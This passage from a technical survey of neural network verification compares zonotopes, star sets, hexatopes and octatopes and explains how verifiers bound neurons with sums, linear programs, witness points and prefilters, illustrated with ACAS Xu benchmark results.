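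### Boxes in place of star sets

Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, choose zonotopes over star sets because zonotopes are smaller. They predict which states a car can reach over the next few moments, using six variables for its position, heading, speeds and rate of turn. They put the size of a star set at around 10⁵ numbers and that of a zonotope at 2n for n variables, or 12 here.

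These figures compare star sets with boxes, not with zonotopes in general. The formula that Fan and colleagues use describes a box, which in six dimensions takes 12 numbers, a centre and a radius for each variable. A zonotope with six generators in six dimensions takes 42. Fan and colleagues do not break down the figure of 10⁵ numbers for star sets. Their definition allows only as many generators as dimensions, so a star set would need about 14,000 inequalities to reach that size.

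A box loses all relations between the variables, and the error grows when a verifier converts to a box after every step. Applying the running example's affine map twice, without ReLUs, doubles the sides of the input square, giving [−2, 2]², with area 16. A zonotope stores this result exactly in six numbers. A box needs only four, but if the verifier encloses the set in a box after each map, the result is [−4, 4]², with area 64.

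Fan and colleagues also give up the guarantee that the computed set contains every reachable state. They train a neural network to predict the next box from the current one, using examples from the star-set tool NNV, whose results they convert to boxes at each step. In tests with a single car, the predicted boxes covered 98.6% of NNV's position range after one step and 95.1% after five. The car may be able to reach positions in the uncovered part, and they acknowledge that this could cause errors in safety verification. These percentages do not measure the accuracy lost by giving up star sets, because the reference sets are boxes too.

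The safety verdicts matched NNV's in all 100 random tests with one car and all 100 with two. With no disagreements in 100 tests, the true disagreement rate could still be up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. In the single-car tests, the time per step fell from 10.25 seconds to 0.10. Since both methods pass boxes from one step to the next, this speed-up comes from replacing NNV's computation with a trained network, not from using zonotopes instead of star sets.

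## Finding bounds: a sum for zonotopes, linear programs for the others

To decide whether to split at a neuron, a verifier needs the smallest and largest values of the neuron's input over the current set. One short sum gives both values for a zonotope, but a star set requires solving a linear program for each. Much of the progress in exact star-set analysis has come from solving fewer of these programs.

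### The sum for a zonotope

Suppose we want the largest value of v·x over a zonotope, for some direction v. Every point has the form x = c + Gα, so

v·x = v·c + α₁(v·g₁) + … + αₚ(v·gₚ),

where g₁, …, gₚ are the generators. Each αᵢ ranges over [−1, 1] independently of the others, so we can maximise the terms one at a time. The best choice is αᵢ = 1 if v·gᵢ is positive and αᵢ = −1 if it is negative, and either way the term contributes |v·gᵢ|. The minimum uses the opposite signs. The two bounds are therefore

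v·c + Σ|v·gᵢ| and v·c − Σ|v·gᵢ|.

Bak and colleagues give the same rule, although their formula misprints the generators gᵢ as entries of v.

For the input of neuron j, the direction v selects the j-th coordinate, so v·gᵢ is the entry of G in row j and column i. In the running example, the first neuron has c₁ = 0 and the row (1, 1), so its range is 0 ± (1 + 1), or [−2, 2]. Bounding a layer of 50 neurons with five generators takes 250 absolute values and about as many additions, with no search.

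The maximising signs also give a point where the maximum occurs. Koller and colleagues use such points to look for counterexamples. They take the coefficients of an extreme point of the output enclosure, compute the input with the same coefficients, and run the network on it.

The sum handles only one inequality at a time. If several inequalities define the unsafe set U, a zonotope is disjoint from U whenever at least one of them fails at every point of the zonotope. But the zonotope may also be disjoint from U when each inequality holds somewhere on it. For example, the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2 has points with z₁ ≥ 1.5 and points with z₂ ≥ 1.5, but none with both. The unsafe set of ACAS Xu property 3 has four inequalities, so the sum can prove a zonotope safe but cannot always determine whether it intersects U.

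### Linear programs for star sets and halfspace polytopes

In a star set, the predicate ties the coefficients together, so choosing each αᵢ separately could produce a point outside the set. The verifier instead has to solve

maximise (vG)α subject to Cα ≤ d,

and add v·c to the result. This is a linear program with p variables and q constraints. For an H-polytope, the corresponding problem is to maximise v·x subject to Ax ≤ b, with n variables and m constraints. In a 50-neuron layer of an ACAS Xu network, the star set's program has five variables and at most 310 constraints, while the H-polytope's has 50 variables. A V-polytope needs no linear program, only a comparison of its corners.

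On the piece of the running example where both neurons are on, a next-layer neuron with input y₁ + y₂ + ½ receives 2α₁ + ½. If we ignored the cuts and let α range over the whole square, the sum would give [−1.5, 2.5], and the neuron would look unstable. But the piece's predicate includes −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 and −α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0. Adding these inequalities gives −2α₁ ≤ 0, so α₁ cannot be negative, the true range is [0.5, 2.5], and the neuron is always on. A linear program finds which inequalities to combine and with what weights, which the sum does not do.

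An emptiness test is also a linear program, but it has no function to maximise. The solver only has to find an α that satisfies the predicate or show that none exists. Checking a final piece against U takes one such test, however many inequalities U has.

### The simplex method and the complexity of linear programming

The usual algorithm is the simplex method. It starts at a corner of the region that the constraints define and moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a better value, repeating this until no neighbour is better. Because the region is convex and the function is linear, a corner with no better neighbour is the best point overall. The method does not need a list of the corners. In p dimensions it represents its current corner by p constraints that hold with equality, and each move replaces one of them. To minimise 2α₁ + ½ in the example, it could start at the corner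 (1, 1), where the value is 2½. The neighbour (1, −1) has the same value and the neighbour (0, 0) has the value ½, so it moves to (0, 0) and stops.

Linear programs have had polynomial-time algorithms since the ellipsoid method of 1979. But the number of arithmetic operations may grow with the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations would depend only on the numbers of variables and constraints. Finding such an algorithm was still an open problem in February 2026. Natura (2026) had just proved in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* that short routes to the best corner of the feasible region exist if a method may also leave the edges, but no algorithm was known for finding them. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial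 algorithm.

The same release included OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Kalai (2026) explains in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that, according to the conjecture, a path along edges between any two corners of a polytope never needs more steps than some polynomial in the dimension and the number of facets. The disproof constructs polytopes with corners further apart than that, so a simplex method that only walks from corner to corner can't run in polynomial time in the worst case, whatever rule it uses to choose the next edge.

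None of this changes much for a verifier. According to Huiberts, the smallest of the new polytopes has dimension 10 to the power 10¹⁹, and practical solvers do not move strictly from corner to corner. They slightly perturb the constraints or the function, and with perturbed constraints the simplex method does run in polynomial time. The programs for ACAS Xu also have only five variables, and for any fixed number of variables, there are known algorithms whose running time is proportional to the number of constraints. The difficulty here is the number of linear programs, since each one is easy to solve.

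### Counting the linear programs

Each neuron takes two linear programs, so one piece needs 100 to pass through a 50-neuron layer, and a path through all six layers needs 600. The property 3 instance on which Tran and colleagues obtained 421 star sets would therefore take 252,600 linear programs. Bak and colleagues counted 484,555 paths for property 2 on network 4-2, which would take about 291 million. These figures are upper limits, because paths that separate late share their earlier bounds.

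Bak and colleagues' optimised verifier went through all 484,555 paths in 655 seconds on one thread, or about 1.35 milliseconds per path. Solving 600 linear programs per path would have left 2.3 microseconds for each program. Just checking one candidate α against 310 inequalities takes 1,550 multiplications, so a general-purpose solver could hardly have solved a program in that time. Shared paths account for some of the speed, and the steps below account for the rest.

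Solving two linear programs per neuron is still common. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) applies star sets to networks that process graphs, such as power grids or molecules, and solves both programs for every neuron to get tight bounds. The tool NNV also has a "relaxed" mode, described in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, in which the user sets a parameter that determines how many bounds come from linear programs. The rest come from an over-approximation, which saves time but enlarges the output set, whereas Bak and colleagues save time without losing accuracy.

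### A stored witness point

The verifier only has to determine whether a neuron's input can be positive and whether it can be negative, not the input's exact range. Bak and colleagues therefore store one concrete point with every star set and pass it through each affine map and ReLU along with the set. For an ACAS Xu star set, which has a centre and five generators, the extra point increases the number of multiplications by a sixth.

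If the point has a positive value at neuron j, the neuron's input can be positive, so the verifier only has to compute the minimum, which takes one linear program. The neuron is always on if the minimum is 0 or more; otherwise the input can take either sign and the verifier must split. If the point's value is negative, the verifier computes only the maximum and applies the same rule with the signs reversed. It might need both linear programs only when the value is exactly 0.

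After a split, each of the two sets needs its own witness. The old witness lies in one of them. The other gets the point where the solver found the minimum or maximum, since the neuron's input has the opposite sign there. In the running example, suppose the witness for the piece with both neurons on comes from α = (1, −1). For the neuron with input y₁ + y₂ + ½, the input is 2½ at the witness and the one linear program returns a minimum of ½, so there is no split. For a neuron with input y₁ + y₂ − 1, the input is 1 at the witness and the minimum is −1, at α = (0, 0), so the set splits. The half where this neuron is on keeps (1, −1) as its witness, and the half where it is off gets (0, 0).

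The answer stays exact because the witness is a member of the set, and the verifier uses it only to prove that a sign occurs, not to rule one out.

### A zonotope that skips the cuts

Bak and colleagues also carry a zonotope alongside each star set as a prefilter. The zonotope starts as the input box, which it represents exactly. The verifier applies each affine map to both sets, and when a neuron is off, it sets that neuron's coordinate to 0 in both. When the verifier cuts the star set, it leaves the zonotope unchanged. Skipping a cut only leaves extra points in the zonotope, so the zonotope always contains the star set.

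At each neuron, the verifier computes the zonotope's range first. If that range lies on one side of 0, so does the star set's range, and the verifier doesn't need a linear program. Otherwise it uses the witness and one linear program. In the example, a next-layer neuron with input y₁ + y₂ + 2 has the range [0, 4] over the uncut zonotope, so it is always on. With ½ in place of 2, the range is [−1.5, 2.5], and the verifier has to solve a linear program. The verifier never splits on the zonotope's range alone, so a loose zonotope can't create a spurious piece, though it can add unnecessary computation.

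Unlike DeepZ's zonotope, this one follows a single on-off pattern and never gains a generator. Its only error comes from omitting the cuts. This error grows along a path because each affine formula holds only on a shrinking part of the input box, but the zonotope applies it to the whole box.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) adapts the prefilter to compare two networks, such as an original and a compressed version. Both networks' outputs are expressed in the same coefficients α, so subtracting one network's centre and generator matrix from the other's describes the difference between the outputs. The zonotope sum then bounds the largest difference, and if the bound is too loose, the method solves linear programs over the star set.

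### Shrinking the box

A zonotope can't store a cut, but a cut can sometimes shrink the box of values its coefficients take. Bak and colleagues let each coefficient range over its own interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] instead of [−1, 1]. The maximum is still a sum, to which each coefficient contributes the larger of lᵢwᵢ and uᵢwᵢ, where w = vG. The zonotope and the star set undergo the same maps and have the same c and G, so the program stores c and G once and adds only the 2p interval endpoints.

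After a cut, the tightest possible box takes 2p linear programs, which find the minimum and maximum of every αᵢ over the predicate. For ACAS Xu that means ten. The alternative considers only the new inequality f·α ≤ g and needs no solver:

1. Find the corner of the box where f·α is smallest, taking lᵢ where fᵢ is positive and uᵢ where it is negative.
2. If f·α exceeds g even there, the inequality excludes the whole box and the set is empty.
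3. Otherwise, let s be the difference between g and this smallest value. Moving αᵢ away from the corner by a distance t raises f·α by t|fᵢ|, and moving the other coefficients can only raise it further. So αᵢ can move by at most s/|fᵢ|, and the program cuts its interval to that length if it is longer.

Cutting the piece on which the first neuron is on and the second is off at α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1 adds the constraint −α₁ − α₂ ≤ −1. Over the square, the left side is smallest at the corner (1, 1), where it equals −2, so s = 1. Each coefficient can therefore fall by at most 1 from its upper limit, and the box shrinks from [−1, 1]² to [0, 1]², a quarter of its original area.

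The shortcut fails when only a combination of inequalities restricts a coefficient. On the piece with both neurons on, neither −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 nor −α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 tightens the bounds of the square by itself, because each leaves a triangle that still touches all four sides. Together they imply α₁ ≥ 0, and linear programs over the whole predicate give this bound. The box becomes [0, 1] × [−1, 1], and the zonotope sum for the neuron with input 2α₁ + ½ becomes [½, 2½], so that input is always positive.

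Either way, the new box contains every α that satisfies the predicate, so the zonotope still contains the star set and the prefilter's results remain valid.

### Bounding a whole layer at once

The order in which the verifier computes bounds also affects how many linear programs it solves. If it computes each neuron's bounds only when it reaches that neuron, a split early in the layer doubles the work for all later neurons. For example, if only the first of 50 neurons causes a split, and the verifier uses neither the prefilter nor the witness, it solves two linear programs for that neuron and then 98 in each half, 198 in total.

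The verifier can instead bound all 50 neurons before the first split, which takes 100 linear programs. A neuron that is always on or always off over the whole set stays that way in both halves, because cutting a set can only narrow a neuron's range. The verifier can therefore skip these neurons after the split and recompute bounds only for the undecided ones, and the result is still exact. If 40 of the other 49 neurons are settled at the start, the remaining nine take 36 more linear programs over the two halves, for a total of 136. If none of the 49 is settled, the total is 296, compared with 198 for the simpler order. In this example, computing bounds early takes fewer linear programs when at least 25 of the 49 are settled.

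### What each step saved

Bak and colleagues tested the steps on ACAS Xu properties 1 to 4, each on all 45 networks, for a total of 180 instances. They set a limit of ten minutes per instance on a laptop with six cores and 32 GB of memory. The table shows how many instances each version solved, based on their published run times, and lists two of those times in seconds. Each row adds a step to the row above, except that the two ways of shrinking the box are alternatives.

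| Version of the verifier | Solved, of 180 | Property 3, network 1-1 | Property 1, network 1-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 90 | 561 | over 600 |
| Depth-first search | 124 | 526 | over 600 |
| Minimum and maximum instead of two trial cuts | 131 | 232 | 399 |
| Witness point | 147 | 116 | 166 |
| Zonotope prefilter | 147 | 80 | 159 |
| Whole-layer bounds | 152 | 58 | 129 |
| Shrinking the box with linear programs | 157 | 103 | 65 |
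| Shrinking the box without them | 166 | 58 | 50 |
| 12 threads | 180 | 12 | 10 |

The first improvement, depth-first search, is unrelated to bounds. It follows one piece to the output before starting on the next, while breadth-first search advances all pieces together. All 34 instances that depth-first search gained are unsafe, so the verifier can stop at the first violation. On safe instances, both orders must visit every piece, and they took similar times.

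The version in the third row finds a neuron's sign by computing the minimum and maximum of zⱼ. The earlier versions made two copies of the star set, cut one at zⱼ ≥ 0 and the other at zⱼ ≤ 0, and tested whether each was empty. Computing the minimum and maximum gives more information than the verifier needs, but it avoids the copying and was faster. Adding the witness then cut the times by half or slightly more, as expected, since it replaces two linear programs with one.

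The zonotope prefilter doesn't seem to help solve more instances, but it did save time on many that were already within reach. On property 3 and network 3-2, for example, it reduced the time from 117 seconds to 53. But on property 1 and network 1-8, the time rose from 409 seconds to 434. Bak and colleagues noticed that on the slowest instances the zonotope's range nearly always included 0, so the verifier had to solve the linear program anyway. They therefore shrank the box, which cut the time in the property 1 column from 129 seconds to 50.

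Using linear programs to shrink the box helped on long runs but slowed many short ones. On the property 3 instance in the table, the time rose from 58 seconds to 103. The shortcut finds a looser box, but it was at least as fast on almost every instance. Bak and colleagues expect the linear programs to become a greater burden with more inputs. For an image with 784 varying pixels, each cut would require 1,568 linear programs.

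The last 14 instances all concern property 1, which holds on every network, so the verifier had to go through every path. The slowest took 408 seconds with 12 threads. The pieces don't depend on one another, so the work divides well across cores. On a rented 48-core server, the 484,555 paths of property 2 on network 4-2 took about 15 seconds.

The steps are cumulative, so the gain from each depends on the ones before it. The prefilter cut the time for property 3 by nearly half, from 232 seconds to 125, without the witness, but by about a third when the witness was already in place. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned the method to ACAS Xu, although they consider its networks typical of control tasks in size and number of inputs.

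### Rounding errors

So far, "exact" has meant exact in real-number arithmetic. Linear programming solvers normally compute with floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits, and accept solutions that violate constraints within a small tolerance. Bak and colleagues did not account for these errors, mostly because they knew of no fast solver that rounded its results safely outwards.

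Some of these errors do more harm than others. If a neuron's true minimum is slightly above 0 and the solver returns a negative number, the verifier makes an unnecessary split. If the true minimum is −10⁻⁹ and the solver returns 0, the verifier treats the neuron as always on, and for a few inputs it passes on a value as low as −10⁻⁹ where the network gives 0. This error is tiny at first, though later weights can magnify it. It is more dangerous for the solver to wrongly report that a set is empty, because the verifier then discards the set, along with any unsafe outputs in it, and may report that an unsafe network is safe.

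Teuber and colleagues found that solvers behave badly when the feasible set is very small. Such sets arise often when they compare a network with a compressed copy, because corresponding neurons cut the set along almost the same plane. They use 64-bit numbers and discard a branch only after a solver that works in exact fractions confirms that it is empty. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report that a false "infeasible" also occurred at an annual contest for verification tools. The commercial solver Gurobi, running inside the verifier Marabou, returned this answer on problems where counterexamples were expected. Those networks contained products and softmax functions, so the case is little help in estimating how often plain linear programs go wrong, but it shows that the failure can occur in a finished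 tool.

A wrong "unsafe" is easier to catch, because anyone can run the network on the supposed counterexample. The competition runs this check whenever tools disagree. It awards ten points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

Making the zonotope sum safe from rounding errors is straightforward. Lemesle and colleagues explain that PyRAT stores two floating-point numbers for every operation, one rounded down and one rounded up, so that the true result lies between them. The simplex method is harder to make safe because it takes many steps, and which steps it takes depends on the rounded numbers.

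A verifier can still get a safe bound from an unreliable solver. Besides the best point, a solver returns a list of non-negative weights λ, one for each constraint, which show how to combine the constraints into a proof of the bound. To bound w·α from above, we split w into λC and a remainder w − λC. Since Cα ≤ d and the weights are not negative, λCα is at most λ·d. The remainder is a linear function over the coefficient box, so the zonotope sum bounds it. If every coefficient lies in [−1, 1], this gives

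w·α ≤ λ·d + Σ|(w − λC)ᵢ|.

The inequality holds for any non-negative weights, so errors in λ make the bound looser but never wrong. A program only has to evaluate the right side with outward rounding. In the example, the exact proof that −2α₁ ≤ 0 gives each of the two cuts a weight of 1. If the solver instead returns 0.999 for the first weight, the remainder is (−0.001, −0.001) and the bound becomes −2α₁ ≤ 0.002. The neuron's input is then at least ½ − 0.002 = 0.498, so the neuron is still provably always on.

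Even if the verifier's arithmetic is safe, its result may not hold for the deployed network, because that network rounds too. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that floating-point results depend on the order of operations. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. They built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or the order of the additions, and every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour. Even a verifier that computes in exact fractions would miss it, because it would analyse the real-number network rather than the one that runs. These networks were designed to deceive, and an ordinary trained network probably deviates much less from its real-number version.

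### Bounds without a solver

Setting all the weights λ to 0 in the inequality above gives the zonotope sum, and the best possible weights give the optimum of the linear program. Any choice in between gives a valid bound that requires only matrix products and sums. A verifier can therefore improve the weights step by step and stop when the bound is good enough, and it can do this for thousands of sets at once on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN, which Brix and colleagues describe, tightens its bounds this way by gradient ascent and includes the split constraints in its bound computation on the graphics processor.

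Star-set tools have only partly moved in this direction. Bak's tool nnenum, which contains the steps described above, has gained a second type of prefilter that tracks one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), it still runs on CPUs and solves its remaining linear programs with the free library GLPK or, optionally, Gurobi.

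Koller and colleagues use zonotopes with inequality constraints, which are star sets whose predicate includes the box [−1, 1]ᵖ. They compute approximate bounds with matrix operations alone, because exact bounds would take two linear programs per dimension, and linear programs are a poor fit for graphics processors. The approximate bounds are looser, so the verifier may have to split the input set more often.

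Avoiding linear programs does not always make verification faster. *Fit-LRP* (2026) presents a method that optimises a network's final bound exactly by linear programming. The method runs only on CPUs, but it was faster than leading GPU-based verifiers on some especially hard instances because its tighter bounds left far fewer subproblems. *Fit-LRP* describes combining the two approaches, with intermediate bounds computed on GPUs and the final bound by linear programming, as an open problem.

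## Sets between zonotopes and star sets

Zonotopes and star sets both represent points as c + Gα and differ only in the constraints they allow on α. A zonotope allows one interval per coefficient, while a star set allows any linear inequality. *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* (Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) studies two intermediate options.

| Set | Inequalities allowed on α | Different left sides, five variables |
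|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | bounds on a single αᵢ | 10 |
| Hexatope | also αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b | 30 |
| Octatope | also αᵢ + αⱼ ≤ b and −αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b | 50 |
| Star set | any linear inequality | unlimited |

With two variables, the allowed inequalities enclose a shape with at most six sides for a hexatope and eight for an octatope, hence the names. Like star sets, both pass through affine layers exactly.

In the running example, the second neuron cuts the input square along α₁ − α₂ = 0, and a hexatope can represent either half exactly. The first neuron cuts it along α₁ + α₂ = 0, and those halves require an octatope.

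### Bounds from the cheapest flow

Bak, Dohmen and colleagues ask in an earlier conference paper, *The Octatope Abstract Domain for Verification of Neural Networks*, whether minimum-cost flow could replace linear programming in verification. A minimum-cost flow problem has nodes joined by one-way edges. Some nodes supply goods, others need them, and each edge has a cost per unit shipped. The task is to find the cheapest way to meet every need.

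To bound w·α over a hexatope, a program builds a flow network with one node for each coefficient αᵢ and a node 0 for the constant α₀ = 0. A bound such as α₁ ≤ 1 then becomes α₁ − α₀ ≤ 1. Each inequality αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b gives an edge from node j to node i with weight b per unit of flow. The net flow into node i must equal wᵢ, which can be negative, and node 0 balances the total.

The maximum of 2α₂ − α₁ over the half of the input square where the second neuron is on, so that α₂ − α₁ ≤ 0, can be found by solving a flow problem. Node 2 must receive two units, and nodes 0 and 1 supply one each. The bounds of the square give edges of weight 1 in both directions between node 0 and each of the other nodes. The cut adds an edge of weight 0 from node 1 to node 2. The flow with the smallest total weight sends both units directly to node 2, for a total of 1. This is the maximum, and it occurs at α = (1,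 1). Without the cut, node 1's unit would have to travel through node 0, which adds a weight of 2 and raises the total to 3, the same value that the zonotope sum gives.

The method works because a shipping plan assigns a weight to each inequality. The plan above gives α₂ − α₁ ≤ 0 and α₂ ≤ 1 a weight of 1 each, and adding them yields 2α₂ − α₁ ≤ 1. Every valid plan gives an upper bound in this way, and by linear programming duality the cheapest plan gives the tightest one.

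Octatopes need one more step because their constraints can include sums of two variables as well as differences. The program replaces each αᵢ with two variables, αᵢ⁺ for αᵢ and αᵢ⁻ for −αᵢ. The inequality −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 then becomes two differences, α₁⁻ − α₂⁺ ≤ 0 and α₂⁻ − α₁⁺ ≤ 0. In a solution, αᵢ⁻ may not equal −αᵢ⁺, but setting αᵢ = ½(αᵢ⁺ − αᵢ⁻) always satisfies the original inequalities.

On the piece of the running example with both neurons on, maximising −2α₁ is equivalent to sending one unit of flow from node 1⁺ to node 1⁻ at minimum total weight. The direct edge, which comes from α₁ ≥ −1, has weight 2. The two cuts add a route through node 2⁺ with total weight 0, so −2α₁ ≤ 0 and α₁ cannot be negative. The zonotope sum in the previous section did not give this bound, and finding it required a linear program.

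When Bak, Dohmen and colleagues wrote their paper, strongly polynomial algorithms existed for minimum-cost flow but not for general linear programs. OpenAI's algorithm of November 2026 has since removed that theoretical advantage. The out-of-kilter algorithm that the paper describes never had this advantage, because its running-time bound grows with the largest coefficient of the function.

A practical advantage is still possible, because a solver can exploit the simple structure of a flow network. The paper cites an estimate that the network version of the simplex method is 200 to 300 times faster than the general one. In the paper's test, however, the flow solver was about 11 times slower than a general solver. On property 4 and ACAS Xu network 2-7, the commercial solver Gurobi took an average of 0.17 milliseconds per bound, while building and solving the flow problem with the Python library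 networkx took 1.9 milliseconds. The flow solver also failed on about 0.65% of calls because of numerical problems. Because the test compares a highly optimised product with a general-purpose library, it gives little indication of how fast a well-engineered flow solver could be.

### Why the cuts are still inexact

A neuron's cut has coefficients that come from the network's weights, and in a trained network these are almost never equal in size. Suppose that a neuron keeps the part of the input square where 2α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1. This is a triangle with corners (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) and area 1. Neither a hexatope nor an octatope can store this inequality, so each has to enclose the triangle using the inequalities it allows:

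- The octatope can use α₁ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, which leave an area of 1.5.
- The hexatope can use α₁ ≥ 0, but no difference helps, so it keeps a rectangle of area 2, the same as a zonotope's box.

If the neuron's constraint were 2α₁ − α₂ ≥ 1 instead, the hexatope could use α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 and would be as tight as the octatope.

To find the tightest enclosing octagon, an algorithm maximises the left side of every allowed inequality subject to the old constraints and the new cut. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues prove that no other octagon is tighter. Because the new cut is not a difference or a sum, the flow method does not apply, and each maximisation is an ordinary linear program. The number of linear programs grows with the square of the number of variables. For an image with 784 varying pixels, an octatope has about 1.2 million different left sides, compared with 1,568 for a zonotope.

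The paper places hexatopes and octatopes between zonotopes and star sets in expressive power. That is right for a fixed number of variables, but with enough variables a hexatope can describe any polytope. For example, the exact image of the running example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), is the set of points

t₁(2, 0) + t₂(−2, 2), with 1 ≥ t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ 0.

Each of these constraints bounds either one variable or the difference between two. The same construction describes a polytope with r corners using r − 1 variables, one for each step from a corner to the next. A hexatope could therefore represent every cut exactly, but the verifier would have to list the corners, which star sets were meant to avoid. A zonotope cannot represent the triangle, however many generators it has.

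### Counting linear programs

Bak, Dohmen and colleagues tested hexatopes and octatopes as prefilters for exact star-set analysis, replacing the zonotopes used in the previous section. They computed the exact reachable set in seven ACAS Xu cases, four with property 3 and three with property 4. They mainly counted linear programs instead of measuring runtime, because runtime also depends on the code and the solver. The table gives their counts for property 3 on network 1-6, with the totals added. "Contraction" means tightening the prefilter after each cut.

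| Prefilter | LPs for neuron bounds | LPs for contraction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, star sets alone | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotope that ignores cuts | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotope with contraction | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

A prefilter cannot reduce the second column below 1,886 programs, because those programs concern neurons whose input takes both signs, and a prefilter can only rule signs out. A verifier could avoid some of these programs by storing witness points.

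The octatope is best by the count for neuron bounds alone. It removes 811 of the 1,496 avoidable programs that remain with the contracted zonotope, or just over half. The hexatope already removes 747, so most of that gain comes from differences.

Counting the programs used for contraction reverses the order of the four prefilters. The zonotope that ignores cuts needs the fewest programs in total, and the octatope needs more than star sets with no prefilter. Compared with the contracted zonotope, the octatope uses about 126 more contraction programs for every bound program it avoids. The order is the same in all seven cases, and the octatope's total always exceeds that of star sets alone. The hexatope's total exceeds it only for property 3 on network 5-2.

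Part of the octatope's total looks avoidable. The contraction counts in all seven cases are almost exactly in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9, which fits 10, 30 and 90 programs per contraction, but an octatope with five variables has only 50 different left sides. The doubled variables would explain the 90, since ten variables have 90 ordered differences, and each inequality on two of the original variables appears twice among them. Removing the duplicates would reduce the contraction count in the table to about 64,000, still well above the hexatope's.

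The experiment also used witness points to skip contraction programs. Each inequality of the prefilter had a witness point, which was a point of the star set on the inequality's boundary. The verifier solved a new program only if a cut removed that point. The constant ratio suggests that this saved very little.

A faster contraction method would help more. The 2020 verifier by Bak, Tran and colleagues already had one for zonotopes that needs no solver. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues think octatopes need both better contraction and faster flow solvers before they can offer any overall speed-up.

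### Zonotopes with inequality constraints

Kochdumper and Althoff compare star sets to constrained zonotopes, which keep every coefficient in [−1, 1], impose equalities Aα = b, and can represent any bounded polytope. A constrained zonotope is a star set because each equality can be written as two inequalities. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (Raghuraman and Koeln, 2020) shows that representing the intersection of a zonotope and a halfspace as a constrained zonotope requires one new generator and one new equality. A star set needs only one new inequality for the same operation.

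In some network verifiers, a "constrained zonotope" has inequality constraints instead of equality constraints. Lemesle and colleagues use inequalities in PyRAT to tighten the DeepZ relaxation. For an unstable neuron with input x and output y, they add y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, which reduce DeepZ's parallelogram to the triangle around the ReLU's graph. In the running example, these inequalities remove all negative outputs and shrink the octagon of area 7 to a pentagon of area 3.5. The pentagon is smaller than the box of area 4 but larger than the exact triangle of area 2.

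The extra precision takes time. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* bounds how much a network's output changes under *quantization*, which replaces the network's weights and intermediate values with low-precision numbers. In 150 tests on ACAS Xu networks, adding inequalities reduced the average width of the bounds from 361.1 to 230.0 but increased the average time from 0.002 to 0.382 seconds, because computing each bound then required solving a linear program.

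### Carrying the unsafe set back to the inputs

*Out of the Shadows* (Koller et al.) uses inequality constraints to discard inputs already shown to be safe. The title refers to a zonotope being the shadow, or projection, of a higher-dimensional box. The input set and the output enclosure are projections of the same box, because a network layer changes only the projection. A constraint on the outputs therefore also constrains the box's hidden variables, and through them the inputs.

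Suppose that the output enclosure consists of the points c + Gα + Eβ, where α holds the input's coefficients and β holds those that the ReLU relaxations added. An output y is unsafe if Hy ≤ g. Substituting the formula for y gives (HG)α ≤ g − Hc − HEβ. The coefficients β can take any values in [−1, 1], so the method chooses the values that make the right side as large as possible:

(HG)α ≤ g − Hc + |HE|1,

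where |HE|1 adds up the absolute values in each row of HE. Every unsafe input satisfies these inequalities. This is the star set's cut rule with an allowance for relaxation error. If no neuron needed relaxing, the last term would vanish and the inequalities would describe the unsafe inputs exactly.

The remaining input set is the image of a box cut by inequalities, which makes it a star set. Conversely, any bounded star set can be written this way by enclosing its predicate in a box and rescaling the variables, so the two forms are equivalent. Exact star-set analysis keeps every inequality, but Koller and colleagues use the inequalities only to find a smaller box of inputs, then discard them and pass a plain zonotope through the network again. Their list of unfinished subproblems therefore contains only boxes.

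To shrink the box, the method uses the same solver-free calculation as the 2020 star-set verifier. It repeats the calculation up to four times, because a tighter bound on one coefficient can tighten the others, and refines each subproblem eight times before returning to the main loop. When refinement is not enough, it splits an input range or an unstable neuron. The refined set keeps every unsafe input but can drop safe ones, so the method can determine whether the network is safe without computing the full reachable set.

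The method was tested on eight benchmarks from the 2024 verification competition. The table gives the percentage of instances each tool solved, by proving safety or finding a counterexample. It includes the star-set tool nnenum and α,β-CROWN, which solved the most instances.

| Benchmark | *Out of the Shadows* | nnenum | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Equipment maintenance | 100 | 100 | 100 |
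| Image classification, cora | 81.1 | 14.4 | 87.8 |
| Image classification, metaroom | 97.0 | 46.0 | 98.0 |
| Distribution shift | 98.6 | no result | 98.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 100 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Sentence classification | 89.2 | 89.2 | 100 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 100 | 56.2 | 100 |

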